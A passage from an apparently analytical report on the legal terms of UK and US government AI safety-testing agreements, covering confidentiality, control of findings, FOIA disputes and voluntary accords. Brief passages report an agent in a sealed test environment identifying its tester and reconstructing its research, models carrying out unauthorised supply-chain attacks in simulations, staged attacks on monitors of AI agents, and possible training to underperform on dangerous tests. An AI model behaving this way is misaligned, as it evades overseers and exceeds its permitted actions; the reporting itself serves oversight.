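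On balance, the critics are right about GPT-5.6 but have not yet shown that they are right about the framework. The government's leverage over OpenAI came mainly from export controls and its wider influence over the company's business, both of which it would have had without the June order. The order may have helped developers slightly, because they can now cite a presidential text that treats testing as voluntary and suggests a 30-day limit. Soon afterwards, they began negotiating for something more predictable. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of talks in July on standards for releasing advanced models.

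### The White House accord of September 2026

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The accord has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

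The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" over risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to keep their models from hacking other systems. An independent external auditor would assess whether the controls worked, and a committee of each company's board would examine the reports. These steps are all voluntary, though the signatories left open the possibility that they could later become law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

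Trump called the accord "morally binding". The phrase has no settled legal meaning and resembles the honour clause in *Rose and Frank*. Duball reported that officials had announced no enforcement mechanism.

The accord does not expand the government's access to models. The companies choose and hire the auditors, and none of the reported terms requires them to give CAISI or the NSA a model. The accord also covers a different set of companies from CAISI's testing agreements. Nvidia signed it without having a testing agreement, and Microsoft, which has one, did not sign.

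The signatories set their first deadlines on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carried a Reuters report, the six companies agreed to do the following by 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety
- announce a process for putting internal controls in place.

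They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, which is a weaker promise than the others. SpaceX attended for xAI, which it now owns.

These dates make the accord easier to check than most documents governments have signed with AI developers. By January anyone can ask Google whether it has hired an auditor, whereas outsiders cannot tell whether AISI has received "priority" access to the company's models. But the companies set no date for the audits to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who had not yet examined anything. The deadlines also did not change the accord's legal status. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety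 Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding.

### The Paris Call

Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

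Unlike the White House accord, the Paris Call mentions testing directly. Its signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The "outside" testers could be private firms, and "where appropriate" leaves room for a company to decide that a particular model does not need testing. A government institute that wanted to examine OpenAI's next model would still need OpenAI to agree to give it access.

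## How is confidential information protected?

The confidentiality terms of a testing agreement are the most likely to be legally binding, even when the rest of the memorandum is not. Neither side would share much without them, and a promise of confidentiality is easier to enforce than a promise of access. Even if a judge could not determine what "priority technical access" requires, they could determine whether an official had passed a model to an outsider, and could order the official to stop without supervising months of cooperation. Officials in both countries also have some duties of confidentiality under general law, regardless of what they have signed.

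Since none of the four published memoranda has a confidentiality clause, the duties must come from other agreements or from that general law.

### What each side has to protect

The developer usually hands over the more valuable secrets. The main one is the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Anyone who copied its weights could run it without paying and ask it for help that the public version refuses. Testers who only send it questions over the internet still learn what it can do and roughly when it will be released, which would interest rivals and investors. The developer has to share its release plans well in advance because testing takes time. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* estimates that the institute's lightest tests need a few days and its most thorough ones several weeks.

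Some developers also reveal their defences. According to UK AISI's *Blog*, the institute has staged attacks on frontier companies' internal monitors, which watch the companies' own AI agents for misbehaviour. Details of a gap in a monitor would help anyone trying to evade it. Google DeepMind's memorandum with DSIT also covers information about "indicators of accelerating AI progress", which could include evidence of how fast the company's own research is moving.

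The government mainly protects the details of its tests. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) explains that the institute keeps these confidential to prevent manipulation. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly on the dangerous ones. Some questions are also hazardous in themselves. To design a realistic test, UK AISI often needs highly sensitive information about hostile groups and the ways they could cause harm. The US agreements go further and allow testing in classified environments.

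A model can also learn the tester's confidential information. In April 2026, UK AISI reported running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sealed-off part of its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A developer that hosted the model during a test and kept the logs could learn whatever the model had found. A careful agreement would therefore cover logs as well as documents.

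### Duties of confidence in Britain

The simplest protection is an NDA, in which AISI and a developer can define what information is confidential, name the people who may see it and decide how long it must be kept secret. AISI does not appear to have published an NDA with any developer, so outsiders cannot check the terms.

English law also imposes an equitable duty of confidence, which does not require a contract. In *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1968), an inventor named Coco had shown his moped engine to a manufacturer during talks that later failed, and he accused the manufacturer of copying it. Mr Justice Megarry set out three requirements for a claim: the information must be confidential in nature, the recipient must have received it in circumstances that implied a duty of confidence, and the recipient must have used it without permission. Coco met the second requirement but did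 not get an injunction, because his evidence on the other two was weak.

An unreleased model would easily meet the first two requirements. A memorandum's statement that it is "not legally binding" would probably not help an official who leaked the model, because a company that declines to make an enforceable promise of cooperation has not permitted anyone to publish its secrets. The duty also extends to outsiders who know the information is confidential, so a developer could seek an injunction against a newspaper that had received a leaked document.

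British courts have applied similar rules to senior officials. In *Ingenious Media* (2016), the head of tax at HM Revenue and Customs spoke off the record to two journalists about a businessman's film investment schemes. The UK Supreme Court held that he had acted unlawfully, although he had not expected them to publish his comments. The judges relied on a general principle that a public body that receives confidential information for one purpose should not use it for another. An AISI official who briefed a reporter about OpenAI's next model would face the same objection.

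The Official Secrets Act 1989 is narrower but carries criminal penalties. An official or government contractor can go to prison for up to two years for a damaging disclosure about subjects such as security, defence or international relations. The Act would probably cover AISI's findings on how a model could help with a chemical weapon, but not normally Google DeepMind's launch date. It also covers confidential information that Britain receives from another state, which would include test results from CAISI.

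The National Security Act 2023, which replaced the older Official Secrets Acts on spying, sets a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison for obtaining or disclosing a trade secret for a foreign power. The offence would apply to someone who stole a model from AISI for a foreign intelligence service, even if the model contained no government secrets.

### Duties of secrecy in the United States

A developer can ask CAISI for an NDA, and an American court can sometimes infer one. In *Research, Analysis & Development, Inc. v. The United States*, a company sent the government an unsolicited technology proposal, and the government published a synopsis of it in a trade publication. The Claims Court held that the government had broken an implied contract not to disclose the idea, but that the company had failed to prove any damages.

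Federal employees are also subject to the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law that applies regardless of what their agency has signed. The U.S. Code's *Title 18, § 1905* makes it an offence for them to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes or "style of work" unless the law authorises it. An offender can be fined or imprisoned for up to a year, and must be removed from their job. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's archived guidance for prosecutors, *1665. Protection Of Government Property*, they must prove, among other things, that the defendant was a federal employee and disclosed confidential information.

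The Trade Secrets Act has two gaps. First, it doesn't mention outside contractors, apart from a few special groups, so CAISI would need any contractors to sign their own NDAs. Second, the US Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a company cannot sue under the Act. The company can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information, but that is of little use after the information has been released.

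Classification rules protect the government's secrets more than the company's. Under a 2009 executive order, officials may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could damage national security. CAISI's findings about a model might be classified, and the developer's engineers would then need security clearances to read them. The model itself would not become classified just because CAISI had tested it.

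A company might also claim compensation under the Constitution. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government may have to pay if it discloses them after promising secrecy. Monsanto could claim only for pesticide safety data it had submitted in the years when an Act of Congress guaranteed confidentiality. A developer that relied on a CAISI official's written promise would have a weaker case.

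Companies that sign a CRADA get the strongest protection. Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, an agency may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from a CRADA partner. This ban has no time limit. Congress added it in 1989 because companies were refusing CRADAs mainly out of fear that someone would obtain their secrets through a freedom of information request.

A separate rule covers information the research produces. The agency may withhold it for up to five years if it would have counted as confidential had the company supplied it. Since 2021, agencies have been able to extend this to 30 years for information, such as nuclear technology, that needs longer to reach the market. A test score for an unreleased model would probably qualify for protection under this rule. But the U.S. Code permits the agency to withhold such results without requiring it to, so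 CAISI could publish them unless it had promised not to. The CRADA rules clearly cover CAISI's work with Scale AI and OpenMined, but probably not its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not appear to be CRADAs.

### What happened to Spectrum Sciences

A dispute over a machine for assembling bombs best illustrates how a government laboratory can mishandle a partner's secrets. The US Air Force used a conveyor that could lift 4,000 pounds, but the newer guided bombs weighed at least 2,800 pounds each, so the conveyor could sometimes handle only one at a time. In 2000, Spectrum Sciences, a Florida company, began to redesign the conveyor at its own expense, hoping to sell the result to the Air Force.

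In October 2000, Spectrum and the Air Force signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) that the Air Force had drafted, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Inc. v. The United States* (2008). Each side could show the other's proprietary information only to employees and contractors who needed it for the joint work and had signed a confidentiality agreement. Each also had to let the other review results before publishing them. An appendix listed the improvements that Spectrum had already made, including a frame that could carry 6,000 pounds.

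In late 2002, the Air Force decided to hold a competition for a new conveyor. It put the CRADA's project manager on the buying team, along with the head of the unit that had worked with Spectrum. One of them asked Spectrum for photographs without saying they were for a briefing on the competition. The engineer who wrote the specifications had orders not to look at Spectrum's work, but he attended briefings on it. In April 2003, the Air Force sent a draft containing many of Spectrum's ideas to outside companies, including Spectrum's competitors. One of these companies, D&D Machinery, won the contract.

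Judge Francis Allegra held that the Air Force had repeatedly breached the CRADA. It had not obtained the confidentiality agreements, had passed Spectrum's information to staff who did not need it, and had released the draft without letting Spectrum review it. The government argued that Spectrum had failed to mark some drawings as proprietary, but only about 7% of the pages lacked the mark. The judge also doubted that the marking rule could apply to speech, since Spectrum would then have taken a risk whenever its staff talked to the Air Force.

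A second trial, decided in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Incorporated v. The United States* (2011), set the damages. Spectrum's expert valued the loss at $1,721,373 and the government's expert at $477,008. The judge asked what a buyer would have paid for the information at the time of the breach, given the profit it could expect from building the conveyors. He assumed a 15 percent profit margin, discounted future profits by 17 percent a year for risk and delay, and awarded $1,211,754. Spectrum had waited more than six years for a decision on its claim.

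An AI developer would have the same problem if its secrets leaked inside the government. Federal departments buy AI systems, and evaluators from several of them may take part in CAISI's tests. Suppose an evaluator learned about an unreleased xAI model and then helped write the requirements for a contract that Google also wanted. Spectrum won damages for that kind of misuse, but it had a contract that listed its secrets and restricted who could see them. The court dismissed its non-contractual claims early in the case. A developer with only a memorandum would have to prove an implied contract.

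A leaked frontier model would also be much harder to value than a conveyor design. A court could use the same method, but the two sides' experts might differ by billions of dollars, and damages would not reverse the leak.

### Who controls the findings?

A developer may have the right to review a report before publication without having the right to stop it. Spectrum's CRADA gave each side "ample opportunity" to review a planned publication and object to it. Either side could insist on removing its own proprietary information, but the clause did not require both sides to consent to the rest. A testing agreement could use the same rule or give the developer a full veto. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have said publicly which rule its agreements use.

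UK AISI's general policy, announced in 2024, is to release "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. That November, it explained that it could not release everything because results "often contain sensitive material". Neither statement makes clear who decides whether a finding is proprietary.

AISI's published results have become much more specific. When it released its first set in May 2024, it identified the five models only by the names of colours. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers could not tell which companies had made the models or whether AISI had tested the latest versions. A business could not use these results to choose between two models.

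By December 2024, AISI and its American counterpart were naming the models they tested. According to NIST, they tested OpenAI's o1 for its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and gave OpenAI their findings before it released the model. OpenAI's safety report, the *o1 System Card* (2024), mentioned the tests but stated that they were "not included in this report". The institutes published their results 13 days after the release, so readers of the system card on launch day knew that two governments had tested o1 but not what they had found. OpenAI had time to ask for changes, though there is no public record of whether it did.

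Some of UK AISI's recent publications are plainly unwelcome to the developers. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A month later, it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a similar attack during one of AISI's own tests. If developers have a veto, they are not using it to suppress all bad news, but they may still have blocked or softened other reports without the public knowing.

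CAISI has left more of the publishing to companies. When it found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2025, NIST issued a short notice and sent readers to the companies' blogs for the details, so the companies could choose what to reveal. CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment in July 2026, but it covered Kimi K3, a Chinese model that they could presumably test without the developer's help.

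Joint research needs a different rule from safety testing. Isaac and Larter wrote that Google DeepMind and AISI would produce joint reports, and all co-authors normally have to approve a text. Shared approval is reasonable for a paper on research methods, but it would be a poor way to publish a safety test of a co-author's own product.

### Sharing with other agencies and governments

Governments share test results well beyond the people who run the tests. In Britain, AISI's results inform its daily work with companies, "national security partners and international counterparts", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In the United States, the experts on the TRAINS Taskforce presumably see at least some of CAISI's results, since they give feedback on its tests. A clause like the one in Spectrum's CRADA would allow this only if those experts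 needed the information for work under the agreement. CAISI has presumably negotiated wider terms, since NIST says CAISI's agreements include both information-sharing and the use of evaluators from across government. The Trade Secrets Act applies to every federal employee who receives the information, whichever agency they work for.

US AISI and UK AISI agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research insights and access to models, according to UK AISI. They tested o1 independently but worked together to interpret the results (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), so each must have seen at least some of the other's findings.

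Different legal protections apply when confidential information passes from the United States to Britain. The Trade Secrets Act does not cover British officials, and a contract between OpenAI and CAISI does not bind AISI. An AISI researcher who received OpenAI's secrets from CAISI would instead owe an equitable duty of confidence, and might be subject to the Official Secrets Act. It would be safest for the developer to agree to the exchange in advance, since CAISI could otherwise break its own promise of secrecy by sharing the information.

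More institutes are joining these exchanges. Britain's memorandum with the Australian Government covers information about emerging AI capabilities and risks. A developer that gives AISI confidential information therefore needs to know whether AISI may pass it to Australia, and on what terms.

### Does secrecy make testers less independent?

Developers have a good case for secrecy about weaknesses they have not yet fixed. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated technique for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended AI systems. If the institute published a working attack before the companies could respond, criminals could use it immediately. Developers also need to protect their designs from rivals, and they can stop cooperating if a government is careless with confidential information. Companies likewise stayed away from CRADAs until Congress protected their secrets.

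The researchers object that a tester who needs permission to publish is not fully independent. UK AISI itself argued that outside evaluations are legitimate because evaluators are independent and have no conflicts of interest, even in choosing which risks to study. A developer with a veto could allow good results to be published and block bad ones, and readers could not correct for this. Even without a veto, AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access, so its staff have a reason to avoid angering the companies whose models they want to test next.

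These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the developers' case is mainly about details and timing. Security researchers already tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish it later. Google's Project Zero normally gives other companies 90 days to fix a flaw before revealing the details. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have studied how far such methods would work for AI safeguards. A testing agreement could let a developer remove trade secrets and delay the description of an attack for a fixed period, without giving the developer any say over the institute's conclusions. On the published record, AISI seems closer to this model than CAISI does.

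### Could testers warn the public?

Suppose AISI found that a new model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, but the developer still planned to release the model. AISI could not stop the release, but it could tell ministers and the security services. Whether it could also tell the public would depend on what information it disclosed.

English judges can allow a breach of confidence in the public interest. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines gave a newspaper internal documents casting doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal let the newspaper publish because drivers might have been wrongly convicted. AISI would have a similar argument for a short warning about a dangerous model, but a much weaker one for publishing the method or the model's technical details. An NDA would make a judge more cautious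 but would not rule the argument out.

An individual official who disclosed such information would take a greater risk. In 2002 the House of Lords ruled, in the case of the former intelligence officer David Shayler, that the Official Secrets Act has no public interest defence. British employment law protects workers who reveal a danger to health or safety, unless revealing it is a crime.

In the United States, CAISI could issue a warning if it had legal authority and revealed no trade secrets. The ban on disclosing a CRADA partner's secrets has no exception for emergencies, but a warning such as "this model can help a novice attack a power grid" might not reveal a secret. The company might still sue over the warning. Crowell & Moring's *Damages Available For Government Breach of CRADA* (2010) describes a CRADA partner's claim that the Marine Corps had criticised it in public and made its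 food trademarks harder to market. In *D'Andrea Brothers LLC v. USA* (2013), a U.S. Court of Federal Claims judge held that the government had breached its duty of good faith, but awarded no damages because the company would have lost the money anyway. CAISI could defend an accurate warning about a serious danger more easily than the government could defend its conduct in that case.

Federal law also protects employees who reveal a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It does not protect public disclosure of classified information or of anything that a statute specifically forbids them to reveal, and the Trade Secrets Act may be such a statute. An employee who was unsure could still be protected by taking the finding to an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing within an agency.

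## Are the terms published?

The British and Australian memoranda are online in full, but the documents that govern testing are not. No access agreement between AISI and a developer appears to be public, nor does the full text of any CAISI agreement. The White House has refused to publish its framework for reviewing models before release, even after a lawsuit.

| Document | Full text public? | Best public account |
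|---|---|---|
| UK memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Yes | The texts themselves |
| Australia's memorandum with Anthropic | Yes | The text itself |
| Research memorandum between AISI and Google DeepMind | No | Announcements by both parties |
| AISI's access terms with any developer | No | Passing remarks by AISI and the companies |
| CAISI's 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic | No | NIST's announcement |
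| Renegotiated versions of those memoranda | No | A mention in NIST's announcement of May 2026 |
| CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | No | NIST's announcement of May 2026 |
| Voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 | No | Press reports based on people who attended briefings |

Governments have published the texts that disclaim legal force and withheld the ones most likely to contain binding promises. There may be innocent reasons for this, since ministers wrote the memoranda as announcements, while an access agreement may describe a company's security in detail. But MPs seem to have no more information than the public. When one MP asked about deliverables, a minister pointed to the published memoranda.

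### The missing NIST page

NIST announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By the afternoon of 11 May, the link to the announcement led to an error message, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link later redirected to CAISI's website. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no official explanation appears to have followed.

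It is also unclear whether NIST ever restored the page. The text survives because others copied NIST's announcement on the day it came out. Taking the page down did not change anyone's legal duties, but it removed the only official description of the three agreements.

The redirect suggests that someone dealt with the link deliberately, but it doesn't explain why the page disappeared. One possible reason is a dispute over how much CAISI should make public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report, described a fight inside the White House over who reviews new models and how much of that work to make public. Officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the June executive order. But that instruction came weeks after the page disappeared, and nobody has publicly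 connected the two.

### Why the White House kept the framework private

On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 was complete, but would not say what was in it or who had seen it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Officials briefed invited companies on 4 August, and three sources told Axios that only companies taking part in the process would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

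The framework is probably the nearest thing the United States has to a standard access agreement. Trump's order called for it to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, which a developer would want settled before handing over a model. If the framework were public, outsiders could see the terms on which the government expects to receive unreleased models, even without seeing any individual company's agreement.

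The administration has not explained its secrecy in any detail. The official who spoke to Axios said only that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Others defended the decision by citing national security and saying the document was still evolving, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

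National security is the better reason for secrecy, but it doesn't justify withholding everything. Classifying the benchmark is understandable, because a developer could use a published threshold to keep a model just below it. But Trump's order doesn't classify the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told The Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works."

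The claim that the document was still evolving is harder to reconcile with the White House's statement that it was complete. Agencies also publish rules they expect to revise, and a dated first version could have been published.

### Who objected

Smaller developers complained that they did not know the rules and their larger competitors did. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that "a variety of smaller companies" attended alongside the large ones, so size alone did not determine who attended. Developers of open models seem to have fared worst, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left them out of the preview.

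A company planning a release needs the text so that it can tell whether the government is likely to want the model for 30 days, who will be able to use it during that time, and what happens to the logs. A competitor that attended the briefing can build those answers into its schedule.

Outside experts were more concerned about accountability. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described the framework as the rulebook for keeping companies from endangering the public and wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

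In early September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed a letter asking the White House to publish its AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). CBS News found on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. In October, Democrats in Congress were pressing the White House for answers (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

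No official release appears to have followed, and the text doesn't seem to have leaked. People who attended the briefings have described parts of it to reporters. They said, for example, that the government will keep submitted models in a high-security environment and log who uses them. These accounts are useful, but they can't establish the exact wording, which determines whether a sentence is a promise.

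### Asking for the texts under US law

Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, and it must release the record unless one of nine exemptions applies. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release any non-exempt parts it can reasonably separate.

A FOIA request for the testing agreements should go to NIST, which houses CAISI. The centre's staff now also report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). FOIA does not cover the president's closest advisers or White House units that only advise him, so it matters where the records are held. An agreement in NIST's files would remain open to a request, but a later understanding that existed only in an adviser's emails might not.

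NIST would probably rely first on exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from outside. The leading case began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops had received in food stamps. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because disclosure was unlikely to cause the shops substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court reversed and discarded the harm test, which courts had used since 1974. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

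An AI developer can meet that standard easily. OpenAI does not publish its launch schedule or the details of its internal defences, and it would hardly give them to CAISI without a promise of secrecy. That promise then helps CAISI justify refusing a later disclosure request. *New AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, makes a similar point about the June order, describing its confidentiality protections as critical for developers who want to keep their models from spreading through public disclosure requests.

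But exemption 4 covers only information the government obtained from someone else. In a 2010 case brought by the news company Bloomberg, a federal appeals court ordered the Federal Reserve to release details about its emergency loans to banks, because the Federal Reserve had created that information itself by making the loans. By the same reasoning, a promise by CAISI to return its findings within a month would be the government's own information. American judges have disagreed about how to treat terms that both sides negotiated. A determined requester might therefore get a copy of the agreement that shows the duties but redacts the technical details.

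Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act protects information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national security. It could cover clauses about testing in classified environments, but it could hardly cover the agreements' existence, which NIST announced. Judges can review classification decisions but usually defer to officials' predictions of harm.

Agencies can also use exemption 3, which applies when another law requires secrecy, and exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations and legal advice. The ban on disclosing a CRADA partner's secrets would fall under exemption 3.

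### Protect Democracy's requests and lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, was one of the first to request the voluntary framework under FOIA. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had also filed a request by 5 August. The result of his request does not appear to be public.

On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy wrote to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asks each office for the framework's full text, its legal authority, and the names of the companies taking part or invited. It also requests the equivalent records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the government and AI companies use to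 find and fix software flaws.

Protect Democracy did not ask NIST for anything, and none of the six categories in its request covers the CAISI agreements, so those agreements would stay unpublished even if it won everything it asked for.

On 17 August the cyber director's office wrote that it would need more than 20 days to respond because of limited resources. The science office replied that it could not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked for the text in the body of an email. The lawyer who sent the requests, El-Mallawany (2026), wrote in a sworn statement, *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*, that the Treasury and the export control bureau had not acknowledged them by 1 September.

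Protect Democracy sued all four that day in the federal district court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction, an urgent order issued before the case is decided. Its draft order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have required the offices to finish their searches by 15 September and hand over the records by 30 September, with an index justifying anything they withheld.

Judges rarely grant such injunctions in FOIA cases, but they have done so when the records would be of little use later. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) cites a 2006 order for records on the legal basis for warrantless wiretapping, which Congress was then investigating. The organisation argued that its own request was similarly urgent, partly because a law that GOLD EAGLE relies on was due to expire on 30 September. It also argued that the framework was apparently unclassified,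 since the official had implied this to Axios and the administration had shown the framework to private companies.

The judge does not seem to have ruled on the motion, because the two sides reached an agreement in September. Protect Democracy dropped its request for the list of participating developers but still wanted the framework's text, the legal authority, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE and the names of the "trusted partners" that get models early.

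On 30 October the government refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirmed the refusal and reported that it came despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on a small AI news blog, summarises the government's letter and index, which list 30 records totalling 60 pages.

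| Records withheld | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Despite the refusal, the index shows that the framework is only seven pages long. It can hardly cover everything a developer would want settled before handing over a frontier model. Either other documents cover the practical details or the parties work them out case by case.

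The emails also support the press accounts of how the government handled GPT-5.6. In the earliest, sent the day before OpenAI announced its limited release, officials were already telling a lab which partners they had cleared. The latest is from mid-September, so the practice continued after the framework was complete.

The government's only record on legal authority was the draft executive order. A fuller legal analysis may exist elsewhere, for instance at the Justice Department, which Protect Democracy did not sue. But if these four offices searched properly, none has a separate document explaining what law supports the framework.

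Some of the claimed exemptions look open to challenge. Exemption 1 covers only classified records, and the White House official had spoken of the framework as if it were unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the government may have classified the document later, which its rules allow in limited circumstances. According to the letter, disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That claim would be awkward to defend if officials had shown the same seven pages to company staff who lacked security clearances.

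The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for exemption 3. That law keeps secret the threat information companies share with the government, and it is not obvious why it would cover a framework that officials wrote themselves. Exemption 5 protects advice given before a decision, but generally not a final policy that an agency is applying. It also becomes harder to claim once officials have shared a document with outsiders who have their own interests in it.

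The case for withholding the partners' names is stronger. The government told Protect Democracy that it had derived them from confidential customer lists, which closely fit the *Argus Leader* test for confidential information. Hostile hackers could also use the names to learn which organisations had early access to a powerful model.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims in the documents it had reviewed by 6 November. If the dispute continues, the government will have to prove that each exemption applies, and the judge can read the seven pages privately before deciding.

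### Asking for the texts under UK law

In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask DSIT for the agreements that AISI holds. The department has 20 working days to answer, though it can take longer to weigh the public interest. A requester who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal.

DSIT could rely on section 41 of the Act, which exempts information that a public body obtained from someone else if releasing it would be a breach of confidence. The exemption would protect a description of a model's safeguards that Anthropic had sent to AISI, but it is less likely to protect the agreement itself. In 2006 the Information Tribunal ordered Derry City Council to release the terms it had agreed with Ryanair for using the city's airport. The council had not obtained those terms from Ryanair, because the two had agreed them together.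 The tribunal accepted that technical details within a contract might be different.

Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. To rely on it, DSIT must also show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. In the Ryanair case the tribunal decided for disclosure, but that case concerned a possible public subsidy to an airline. No payment to a developer is publicly known, so someone asking for AISI's agreements would have to argue from public safety instead.

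National security is the department's strongest reason for withholding the terms. Section 24 exempts information if secrecy is needed to safeguard national security, again subject to the public interest, and a minister can sign a certificate to that effect. Section 23 exempts anything that came from the intelligence agencies or relates to them, with no weighing of the public interest. AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, so section 23 might cover some clauses of an agreement, but it would be a poor reason for withholding a clause on how much notice OpenAI must give before it stops sharing models.

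No response to a freedom of information request for AISI's access agreements appears to be public. The closest is DSIT's reply to a request about trials under the OpenAI memorandum, but that request concerned the department's activities, not its contracts. The arguments about confidence and national security have therefore not been tested on these agreements.

### What outsiders cannot judge

Without the texts, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that refuses a test has broken a promise. Anthropic's two refusals to submit a model to AISI breached its access agreement if the agreement required the company to provide each new model, but not if it only set conditions for models that the company chose to share.

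It is also unclear whether an American agreement can limit what a company does with AISI. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists, among the unknowns about the framework, whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In September, the White House asked for a US review before AISI's, so a developer could face conflicting commitments to two governments.

Because the terms are unpublished, no one outside the government can check whether it treats companies alike. Microsoft might have accepted stricter terms than xAI, and the public would not know. Microsoft might not know either. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy's page on the lawsuit, accuses the administration of playing companies off against each other and retaliating against AI developers. A published standard agreement would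 make that charge easier to prove or rebut.

The quality of the testing is also hard to assess. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out that both the framework and the government's evaluations are secret, so the public cannot scrutinise the benchmarks companies are meeting. Publishing the agreements would not solve this by itself, but when CAISI publishes nothing about a new model, readers could at least tell whether the developer had the power to veto a report.

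## Can either side withdraw or change the terms?

Either side can withdraw from a published memorandum at any time, without giving notice or a reason. No developer appears to have formally withdrawn. Companies that did not want to share a model have withheld it and let the partnership continue.

### Why most of the memoranda have no end date

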